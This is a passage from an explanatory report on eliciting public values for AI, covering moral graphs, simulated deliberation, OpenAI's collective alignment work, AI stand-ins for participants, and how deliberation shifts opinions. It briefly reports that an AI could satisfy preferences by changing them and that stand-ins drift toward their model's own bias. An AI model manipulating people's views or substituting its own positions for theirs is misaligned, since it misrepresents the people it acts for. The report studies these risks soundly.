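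They define a value more narrowly than this report does, as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing because paying attention to them is part of living well. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might look for one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only looking for quiet reflects a value in this sense. A "values card" gives each value a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. People who say they value honesty can end up with quite different cards, such as one about matching your confidence to the evidence and another about noticing how someone could misunderstand you.

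Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that a chatbot might receive. In the first, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In the second, a parent had a 10-year-old who refused to do homework. The third asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The process typically took 15 minutes:

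1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what an AI should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when they lived by it.
2. The AI turns the answers into a values card, which the participant can edit.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person in the story became wiser.
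4. If a majority agrees that they did, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, ranks the values in each context.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters.

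Participants saw one another's values, and 70% said they learned something about other people's values. But they held no live discussion, so nobody could ask the person behind a card what they meant or challenge their reasons.

### How the graph picks a winner

PageRank gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. Suppose the residents' graph has four values for a chatbot that advises voters: giving an expert's verdict, listing the facts, setting out several viewpoints, and helping people put their own view into words. Arrows lead from giving a verdict and listing the facts to setting out viewpoints, and from setting out viewpoints to helping people put their own view into words.

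With PageRank's usual setting, each value starts with one point and passes on 85% of its total along its arrow:

| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's verdict | 0 | 1 |
| List of facts | 0 | 1 |
| Several viewpoints | 2 | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7 |
| Helping people express their view | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

If we only counted arrows, setting out several viewpoints would win. PageRank instead favours the value that people consider wiser than the popular one. (The arrow between those two values is real, since participants in the trial made the same judgment. The rest of the example is invented.)

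This assumes that if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, then C should also be wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this seemed to hold for one step, but say it needs more research. A single arrow can also decide the result, so it matters a lot whether each one is right.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. When shown where their own value was in the graph, 89% of participants thought its place was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis discussions with equivalent samples, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question.

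The researchers hoped that the graph would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. On the abortion question, they found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in only 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

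### Would the values apply to new questions?

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values cards applied beyond the question that produced them. They showed participants a mix of cards and asked which were wise to use for the message they had chosen. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two questions.

So the cards weren't tied to one question. But a card that just recommended being kind would also pass this test, because it would suit all three messages. The participants also decided where each card applied, whereas a deployed AI would have to decide this itself. A better test would have the AI choose the values for a question it hadn't seen before.

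I wouldn't put much weight on the small number of conflicts in the graph either. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed with a well-told story more than with the change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could measure it by writing equally persuasive stories for the opposite changes and checking whether participants reject them.

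The 2024 paper suggests a method but doesn't train a model. In this method, a system finds the context of each message, looks up the highest-ranked value and rates possible responses by how well they follow it. In a demonstration, GPT-4 looked up values cards while chatting with one of the researchers, who played a parent whose child won't take his Ritalin. The replies followed the cards closely, and a reader could see which card guided each one, which is much harder to do with the principles in a constitution.

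The moral graph records more of what people care about than a list of principles does, including the situations in which each value applies. It is less useful when people's interests conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and that finding a wiser value will not settle them. The residents could probably agree on how a chatbot should advise voters, but they might not agree on whether Ruth should pay the charge.

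### Training a model on the discussion itself

In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested teaching a model to deliberate as people do. He started from the mini-public, a small group, usually chosen by lottery to mirror a population, that deliberates on a public question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such groups allow a well-informed exchange but include few people, while large consultations reach many people without much depth. Leike was more concerned that an AI may face millions of questions about values, when a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

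He proposed four steps:

1. Collect questions about values, starting with difficult messages that chatbots already receive.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts and suggest compromises, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate the participants, using each person's background as part of its input.
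4. When a new question comes up, have copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, then combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to a response. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public debate about whether the response was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the simulated group disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions, with simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

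This method would keep the most from the original discussion, including objections, conditions and changes of mind, whereas a list of principles would contain only the conclusions.

Combining the simulated conclusions would still require a voting rule. Leike's options included ordinary ranked voting and quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on the same issue costs more than the last. Quadratic voting gives a minority with strong feelings more influence. Real voters can undermine it by trading votes in secret, but a developer can prevent simulated voters from doing so.

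### Would the simulation match real people?

The proposal depends on generalisation, meaning that a model trained on how people discussed some questions must discuss new ones as they would. Leike expected the model to do worse on unfamiliar topics and rare views, and wanted developers to keep checking the results against real people.

He considered three measures of success. The first, how well the model predicts the next word, is the usual one in training, but it would mostly reward the model for copying people's phrasing. Second, participants could rate how well the model represents them, but Yun and colleagues' study showed that people can accept a convincing account of themselves without good evidence for it. The third and best measure would compare the simulated group's decision with that of a real mini-public on the same question, but it is also the most expensive because it requires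 the mini-public that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Leike counted it as an advantage that a simulation could include perspectives that nobody in the original groups had, even those of people who don't exist. But he noted that developers can check a simulated participant properly only if its background belongs to a real person who could take part. The simulated people who would add the most to the recorded discussions are therefore the hardest to check.

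Leike listed many drawbacks himself. Most people would have no part in the process, and few would understand the technology behind it. Nobody could be held responsible for a bad decision. The model might reproduce stereotypes from its earlier training, and making the simulated participants more willing to compromise would make them less faithful to the people they imitate. He also thought it was technically hard to simulate people changing their minds. Models have improved a lot since he wrote this in March 2023, but a model that is better at debating won't necessarily change its position when the person it imitates would.

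Other critics object more generally to using language models in democratic decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that we should keep them well away from formal decision-making, although they could help with the informal public debate around it. In *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, the Cosmos Institute argues that democracy involves more than making decisions, because civic life includes taking responsibility with others for shared conditions. Even if a simulation predicted the residents' verdict perfectly, Colin and Ruth would not have had to face each other.

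Leike would presumably answer that his system leaves important decisions to people. That helps, but it isn't always clear which decisions are important. A chatbot's answer to one question about abortion may not matter much, but a policy for answering millions of them could matter a great deal.

### Where does each method have to predict?

Konya and colleagues offer a way to compare these methods. They describe an "alignment system" as any system that uses information about people's preferences to choose actions that bring the future closer to what they want. We can divide its work into sensing what people want, predicting what they would want in other cases, and acting on the result.

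They represent what people want as a table they call the Will matrix. Each row is a person, each column is an item such as a desire or a statement of values, and each number shows how well the item fits what the person wants. If we also know how well each item fits a possible future, we can estimate how much a person would want that future:

score of future k for person i = Σⱼ (fit of item j with person i) × (fit of item j with future k)

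Suppose the table has only two items, "Low earners shouldn't bear the cost" and "Taxes shouldn't go up". Colin scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, while Ruth scores 0.1 and 0.9. The plan for free buses, paid for by a higher income tax on top earners, has a fit of 0.8 with the first item and −0.9 with the second. Colin's score for the plan is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.63, and Ruth's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.73. These scores predict that they will disagree about the buses. But someone has to estimate how well the plan fits each item, and people can disagree about that too.

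Sensing alone could never fill in the whole table. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth contributes one item and that everyone spends an entire year rating items, at ten seconds each. They would complete 0.04% of it. Any system that acts on people's values therefore has to predict most of them, and each method does this at a different point:

| Method | Sensing | Predicting | Acting |
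|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Votes on statements | The trained model interprets general principles in each new case | The model replies |
| Moral graph | Interviews and judgments about stories | The system matches a new message to a context and looks up the top value | The model replies in line with that value |
| Simulated deliberation | Recorded discussions | Simulated participants debate the new question | The combined verdict can change the answer or later training |

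A model given written principles makes the prediction internally, where nobody can inspect it easily. The moral graph shows users part of the prediction, namely which context and value the system chose. A simulated debate is easy to read, but the transcript can sound just like Colin and still reach a conclusion he would reject.

Konya and colleagues also argue that disagreement can be useful to a powerful AI. Widely shared preferences can help it find good actions, but they don't show which actions some people would oppose. Collective Constitutional AI discards statements that divide the groups, so it loses this information. A model trained on the residents' discussion could at least learn what Ruth objects to and why.

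### What have laboratories done with public input?

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should respond to sensitive messages. Each participant read 5 to 20 messages and ranked four possible responses to each. They also explained their choices, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own.

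OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, because the reasoning model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

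The researchers tried two ways of turning the answers into proposed changes. In one, an AI looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new rules and tested whether they improved the match with people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and an AI checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others.

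Unlike Collective Constitutional AI, the project used people's reasons as well as their rankings. But OpenAI describes no discussion among the participants. The deliberation it describes took place in its internal review, where it weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned changes and practical constraints. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, and acknowledged that people had judged each case without weighing trade-offs. It said better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation.

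The company had also run earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 individuals, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways to collect public feedback. The company has also supported more deliberative work, including the moral graph, through the Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

Some critics think laboratories already focus too much on deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that laboratories define democracy in terms of deliberation and selection by lottery, and neglect much else that a healthy democracy needs. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that democratic tools can give AI legitimacy without real accountability. In its 2025 project, OpenAI chose the messages, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make. A discussion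 would have given the company a fuller record of people's reasons, but would not have made it any more obliged to act on them.

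## Can AI stand-ins speak for participants on new questions?

If an AI understood Colin's values from the congestion charge discussion, it should be able to predict what he would say about free buses. AI stand-ins, like those on Habermolt, try to make this kind of prediction. They offer the most direct test of whether an AI has learned someone's values, because we can ask the person the same question and compare the answers. The main experiments so far have each tested something a little easier.

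### What counts as a good stand-in?

Suppose Colin leaves a session early and a stand-in comments on the draft statement for him. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that trying to write exactly what he would have written is both too strict a goal and not strict enough. Most of Colin's wording makes no difference to what the group decides, but small errors can grow as a discussion continues.

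In this work, which dates from a 2023 workshop, they propose judging a "digital representative" by its effect on the outcome:

discrepancy = max L(expected payoffs with the real members, expected payoffs with stand-ins)

Each payoff is how much a member likes the final outcome, and L measures the difference between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum is the largest difference across a range of decision procedures and ways of scoring outcomes. If Colin would give the final statement 5.0 on average when he comments himself and 4.9 when his stand-in does, the difference is 0.1, no matter how different the two comments are.

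Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine. They trained language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write each person's critique of the draft statement. The models received the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what the person had written about other questions. The test covered 462 people and a set of questions that were not in the training data.

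One participant wrote that a wealth tax shouldn't be so severe that rich people leave the country. The larger model, writing for this person, made the same point. But the participant had introduced it with "as I said earlier", so although the question was new to the model, it had probably read the point in the opinion the participant had already given.

When trained stand-ins replaced every critique in a group, the mediator's revised statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques. Untrained models did clearly worse. When a separate language model compared the statements, those based on the weakest stand-ins fell 30% short of those based on real critiques if the whole group was replaced, but only 13% short if one member was. Jarrett and colleagues think the gap is smaller with one replacement because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques.

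Judging stand-ins by outcomes can miss a bad stand-in. If a mediator ignores Ruth, the outcome will be the same whatever her stand-in says, even if it praises new taxes. Taking the worst result over many procedures is meant to catch this, but the experiment used only one mediator and one model of people's payoffs. No participant rated the new statements, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that people's own endorsement would be the most solid test.

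### How much does a stand-in need to know?

On a new question, a stand-in doesn't have the person's opinion, so it has to rely on other information about them. Jarrett and colleagues found that what people had written about other questions helped much more than demographics or a list of positions in predicting their critiques. Adding demographics to those writings made almost no difference.

This suggests that something about a person carries over from one question to the next, but it may not be their values. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the person's exact words, and someone who writes "totally agree" about one draft may well write it about another.

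The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well language models could predict people's policy choices. Augmented democracy is the idea of giving citizens software agents that help them take part in more decisions. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 people chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the choices of the rest. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

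The thesis compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time, which is better than chance. So the models had learned something about people's preferences beyond their political side.

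However, the models' only information about a person was their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two left-wing men of the same age and education in Rio de Janeiro would get identical predictions, even if one cared most about schools and the other about crime. The models were also more accurate for left-wing and college-educated people.

Demographics can still be enough to predict a group. With choices from 5% of the participants, Gudiño-Rosero could explain about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for other participants, based on their demographics, raised this to about 75%. The improvement was larger when a model also used some of a person's own choices to predict the rest, which is closer to what Colin's stand-in would have to do. But the thesis measured these improvements on the group's ranking, where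 mistakes about individuals can cancel out.

Stand-ins on Habermolt have more information about their users because they keep notes from interviews with them. They periodically look for open discussions and join the ones they judge they know enough about. When a user sends a stand-in to a particular discussion, it first interviews them on the topic. Low and colleagues measured how similar the resulting opinions were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions based only on notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic.

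Stand-ins with longer notes about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as similar to each other (0.747) as the platform's own agents were.

Similarity is only indirect evidence, since people may agree. Only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, and those users had chosen to discuss the topic. But if the result holds up, it counts against the idea that these stand-ins had learned values they could apply to other topics. Their opinions were most distinctive when the user had just discussed the topic with them, which a stand-in is supposed to make unnecessary.

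### Who judges whether a stand-in is faithful?

One way to check whether a stand-in speaks for people is to ask them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 746 US adults. Participants helped divide a budget between four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and control over personal data. They did this in three ways, each time on a randomly chosen topic. In the first, a stand-in (a "pluralistic agent") interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In the second, the participant joined the agents' discussion directly. In the third, the baseline, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

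Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, stand-ins 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. By these scores, stand-ins closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report a higher figure, 68%, but it comes from one questionnaire. On ratings that people gave during the process, stand-ins closed about 40% of the gap.

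Participants generally agreed that their stand-in had represented them accurately, though one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Their agreement is useful evidence, but people can be too easily convinced, as in Yun and colleagues' study. A stricter test would have the stand-in fill in the budget using only the interview and compare the result with the budget the participant wanted.

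The other option is to have AI judge. Gudiño-Rosero built AI stand-ins for 138 Swiss lawmakers from two decades of votes, speeches and party documents, and tested them on 12 later proposals that went to a popular vote. Each stand-in wrote a statement of its lawmaker's position. An AI mediator then drafted a "bridging statement" for each party and revised it over five rounds in response to the stand-ins' objections.

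The thesis scored statements by coverage, the share of a party's factions that feel represented. A faction counts if its stand-ins rate the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. If a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, a statement that satisfies only the two largest has 50% coverage, even though those factions contain nine of the 13 lawmakers. The baseline was the party's own press release on the proposal.

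| Party | Proposals where the AI's statement had higher coverage | Same comparison, using lawmakers' speeches on the proposal | Correlation between the two kinds of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
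| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

The AI's statements usually scored better than the parties' press releases, but the comparison favoured the AI. The mediator revised its statements to satisfy the same stand-ins that scored them, while parties write press releases partly to persuade voters and look united. Gudiño-Rosero also gave the stand-ins the lawmakers' actual votes, so they didn't have to predict them.

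The last column comes closest to testing whether the stand-ins represent the lawmakers accurately. A model rated each press release twice on a lawmaker's behalf, once using their record up to 2023 and once using their speeches on the proposal itself. If the record captured what the lawmaker cared about, the two ratings should agree. They agreed fairly well for the Social Democrats but poorly for The Centre, one of the parties where the AI's statements seemed to do best. The Centre's high coverage therefore shows that the stand-ins approved of the statements, but it is weak evidence that the lawmakers would have.

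Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that politicians on the left more often say outright what they want done. The difference could also come from the model's training data. Whatever the cause, a system like this would represent some parties much more reliably than others.

### What happens when stand-ins talk to each other?

A stand-in can start with the right opinion and lose it during the discussion. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) had language models play Republicans and Democrats with invented life stories. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and after each round they rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

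The partisans moved towards the default agent, which kept its position. They moved in the same direction when the default agent wasn't there. Even pairs of Republicans became more moderate when debating each other, whereas people tend to become more extreme when they talk to others who agree with them. To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a model on answers written from a partisan viewpoint. Agents with the same life stories as before then moved towards the model's new bias.

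If Ruth's stand-in comes to support the congestion charge because the underlying model is biased toward it, we learn nothing about which arguments would persuade Ruth. The transcript could still look like successful deliberation, since opponents exchange reasons and end up closer together. To find out what would persuade Ruth, someone would have to show her the same arguments.

These debates used GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, all of which are now old. The similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that newer models may still default to their own views, although those stand-ins weren't debating. In another experiment by Anthis and colleagues, stand-ins for invented people wrote rules for groups of AI agents. They agreed at the earliest possible point in all 1,000 discussions, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some actions. Their agreement could be drift, or the question may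 not have been very divisive. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

Checking each stand-in separately might not reveal the problem. Anthis and colleagues cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which found that groups of interacting agents can develop biases that no agent has alone. So each of five stand-ins could pass a test of how well it predicts its resident, and the five together could still reach a decision that the residents would not.

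The outcome also depends on how each stand-in argues. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of budget discussions among stand-ins for 368 invented people, and measured the share of money that each person's preferred budget and the final budget allocated the same way. For example, budgets of 40/30/20/10 and 25/25/25/25 overlap by 80%. In the version that used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget overlapped with the person's own by 75% on average. When the person had no stand-in, the overlap was 69%, so having one raised it by only about six percentage points.

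Stand-ins had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Those that spoke later in each round also had more influence. When the stand-ins ran on models from different companies, those using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. An observer who inferred the group's values from its budget would partly be measuring whose stand-ins had more influence.

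Gudiño-Rosero prevented drift by keeping each lawmaker's position fixed while the mediator's statement changed. This preserves the lawmaker's view, but a stand-in whose position can't change isn't deliberating. A better stand-in would change its position when the person would, and a developer can check that only by finding out what changes the person's mind.

### Does an accurate stand-in have the person's authority?

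Suppose a stand-in could predict every vote Ruth would cast. Her sister might be able to do that too, but the council wouldn't let her sister vote for her. The council can use a prediction to estimate what Ruth would probably decide, but her vote counts because she cast it, and until she casts it she can change her mind or refuse to take part.

Some of the researchers make this distinction themselves. Jarrett and colleagues say they trained their stand-ins for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability. Gudiño-Rosero never allowed the lawmakers' stand-ins to cast votes of their own. Leike set a similar limit on his simulated mini-publics.

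People also seem to want more than accuracy from a stand-in. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' views of how accurately their stand-in represented them explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between using a stand-in and taking part directly.

Supporters of stand-ins can reply that people already let others act for them. Lawyers and elected representatives have authority because we chose them and can correct or replace them, so they don't need to predict our every choice. A stand-in could gain some authority in the same way if Ruth chose to use it, could see what it said for her, and could change or withdraw it.

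Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their stand-in has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose platform-hosted stand-ins had submitted opinions, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their stand-ins wrote, or they may never have read it.

The few corrections that Low and colleagues could examine were mostly reasonable. Users softened claims that were too strong, for example by describing AI as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. They added considerations the stand-in had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The platform's instructions may have caused some of these problems, since they told stand-ins to take a clear position and avoid words such as "however". Under those instructions, a stand-in could easily say that Gwen supports a charge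 and omit that she does so only if the money goes to buses.

Corrections also have a limited effect, because a user's edit doesn't fix the same mistake in other discussions the stand-in has already joined. The platform can't tell whether the user is correcting an error or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user, which would also help the AI, because only an error shows that it had misunderstood the person.

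Being able to correct a stand-in therefore restores a person's authority only if they do it. A council could instead require people to approve what a stand-in says before it counts, at least for important decisions. This would take some of the time stand-ins are meant to save, but less time than a full discussion would. On the bus question, Colin's stand-in could draft an opinion for him to approve or change. Any changes he made would also give the council a direct test of what the AI had learned about him.

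## If discussion changes people's minds, which values should be learned?

People deliberate partly to find out whether they should change their minds, so their values may change while an AI is learning them from the discussion. If Colin arrives with one view of the congestion charge and leaves with another, the AI has evidence of both, and its developer has to decide which to treat as Colin's.

Suppose Colin arrives opposed to the charge because he thinks it would hurt low earners. Someone proposes a discount for them, and he leaves in favour. Six months later, the council drops the discount to save money and asks the AI whether Colin would still support the charge. The answer depends on what the AI learned:

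| What the AI learned | Its record of Colin | Its prediction without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| His view before the discussion | Opposes the charge | He opposes it |
| His view after the discussion | Supports the charge | He supports it |
| His reason for changing | Supports the charge because low earners would pay less | He opposes it |
| The view he would reach under ideal reflection | Depends on facts he hasn't seen, such as how many low earners drive into the centre | Uncertain |

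Here, his original view and his reason lead to the same prediction, but only by luck. If the council replaced the discount with free bus passes for low earners, his original view would still lead us to predict a no, but his reason suggests he might accept the new plan.

### The views people arrive with

The best argument for learning people's views before a discussion is that nobody in the session, including the AI, has influenced them yet. *Constructive Alignment* warned that an AI can satisfy people's preferences by changing them, and it can't do that if the developer fixes the target before the session starts. The council may also learn more from early views about residents who weren't there, since most of them will form an opinion of the charge without discussing it at length.

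But people often haven't thought much about the views they arrive with. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, attribute this to "rational ignorance": one opinion among millions makes almost no difference, so most people have little reason to study policy. Gwen may not have a view to record. And even a view the AI hasn't influenced can be influenced by others. If Ruth opposes the charge partly because of a misleading leaflet, an AI that learns her original view also learns the leaflet's mistake.

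### The views they leave with

After a good discussion, people know more and have heard the other side, which is the main reason to prefer their later views. Those views can be very different from their earlier ones. Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. They brought 526 registered US voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Another 844 people answered the questionnaires but didn't attend.

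The voters discussed 47 policy proposals, 26 of which had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The people who stayed at home hardly changed their views.

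An AI that had learned only the voters' original views would have been badly wrong about many of them by the end of the weekend, but mostly right again ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined people's answers into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 the following July, so less than a third of the change remained. When participants were compared with people who hadn't attended, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear. The weekend did have a lasting effect on political engagement, and participants voted differently from non-participants a year later.

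Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversal doesn't undermine the poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. That is a fair defence of using the results to advise a government soon after the event. It is weaker for an AI that acts on the results for years, because the participants would be subject to decisions based on views they no longer hold.

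People's views after a discussion also depend on who else took part. When like-minded people talk to each other, they tend to become more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation. One cause he gives is that people hear mostly arguments for the majority's view. If four of the five people in a group oppose the charge, most of the arguments will be against it. The other is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their views to fit in. The deliberative poll counters the first cause with balanced briefings and mixed groups, and the second by collecting people's final answers in confidential questionnaires. An ordinary online discussion may lack both protections.

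Even well-run groups can move in different directions. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compared three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. All three followed the same procedure, but one was held in a place with a wind farm, one where a developer planned to build a wind farm, and one where there was neither. Who sat on the jury affected how far opinions moved and in which direction. So an AI might learn different views from Ruth if she had just spent an evening with four other opponents of new taxes than if she had spent it with Ines and Tomas.

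### The reasons they changed

Niemeyer and Blamey (2005), in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, suggest learning the reasons behind the change instead. They studied a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in Far North Queensland, Australia. Campaigners on both sides had relied on powerful symbols, such as pristine rainforest ruined by bulldozers and an isolated community's right of access. Over four days, 12 randomly selected citizens visited the road, questioned witnesses and wrote a report. Their preferences moved much closer together as they discounted these symbolic arguments.

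Because the result of a deliberation depends partly on its design and on chance, Niemeyer and Blamey argue that the most defensible output is the considered judgements that drove the change, rather than people's final opinions. Reasons are also more useful to an AI than final opinions. If Colin changed his mind because of a traffic forecast that turns out to be wrong, an AI that recorded his reason could identify which part of his view to check with him.

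People may change their minds when nobody is recording. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, analysed the same jury and found that attitudes changed more during the information phase than in the formal discussion. They attribute this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads. An AI that had only a transcript of the formal discussion would have missed most of the change.

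That finding comes from 12 people, but Thompson and colleagues saw the same pattern in all three Scottish juries. They also point out that jurors talk during the information phase, when they question witnesses and chat informally. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with earlier deliberative polls. According to Fishkin and colleagues, people in those polls who only received information barely changed their views. Reading a briefing at home is different from questioning an expert when you know you will soon have to discuss the subject. Fishkin and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements.

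A facilitator could catch more of these changes by asking people about their views at several points and asking why whenever an answer changes. But Colin's reply would still be his own account of his thinking, and people are often wrong about what persuaded them.

### The views they would reach in the end

We could also aim for the views people would hold if they had thought everything through. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described how someone might reach such views. We start with our considered judgements about particular cases, leaving out any that we made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when we stood to gain. We then look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise one or the other until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

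For example, Colin might hold the principle that low earners should never have to pay more to get to work. He might also think the council was right to raise bus fares to fund a night service. He can't keep both views unchanged. He could decide that the fare rise was wrong, or that his principle should allow higher costs when low earners get something valuable in return. The second answer would affect his view of the congestion charge. Rawls added that the equilibrium isn't necessarily stable, because new cases can upset it.

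In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar target for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" means the AI predicts these wishes, and "coherent" means it acts only where different people's predicted wishes agree strongly enough. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that understood what he wanted would give him box B.

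This target is appealing because it would correct people's mistakes without depending on who happened to turn up one evening. But Fred's case is easy because he is wrong about only one fact. To predict what Ruth would think of taxes after years of reflection, an AI would have to decide which arguments she would hear, in what order, and how far she could change and still be Ruth. Different choices might lead to different conclusions, and nobody could ask the more reflective Ruth which is right. Yudkowsky recognised that such predictions could be very uncertain and hard to explain to the person as they are now. If the AI concluded that Ruth would come to love the congestion charge and she found this absurd, she would have good reason to suspect its assumptions.

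### What happens when an AI helps people reflect first?

If much of the change happens in people's heads, an AI might help them think before they talk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral briefing on one policy and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting police use live facial recognition in public.

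Participants then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- In 128 groups, they talked to a chatbot that helped them state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might think. Its instructions told it to stay neutral and not to persuade anyone.
- In 132 groups, they answered the same questions alone in writing.
- In 131 groups, they watched an unrelated video.

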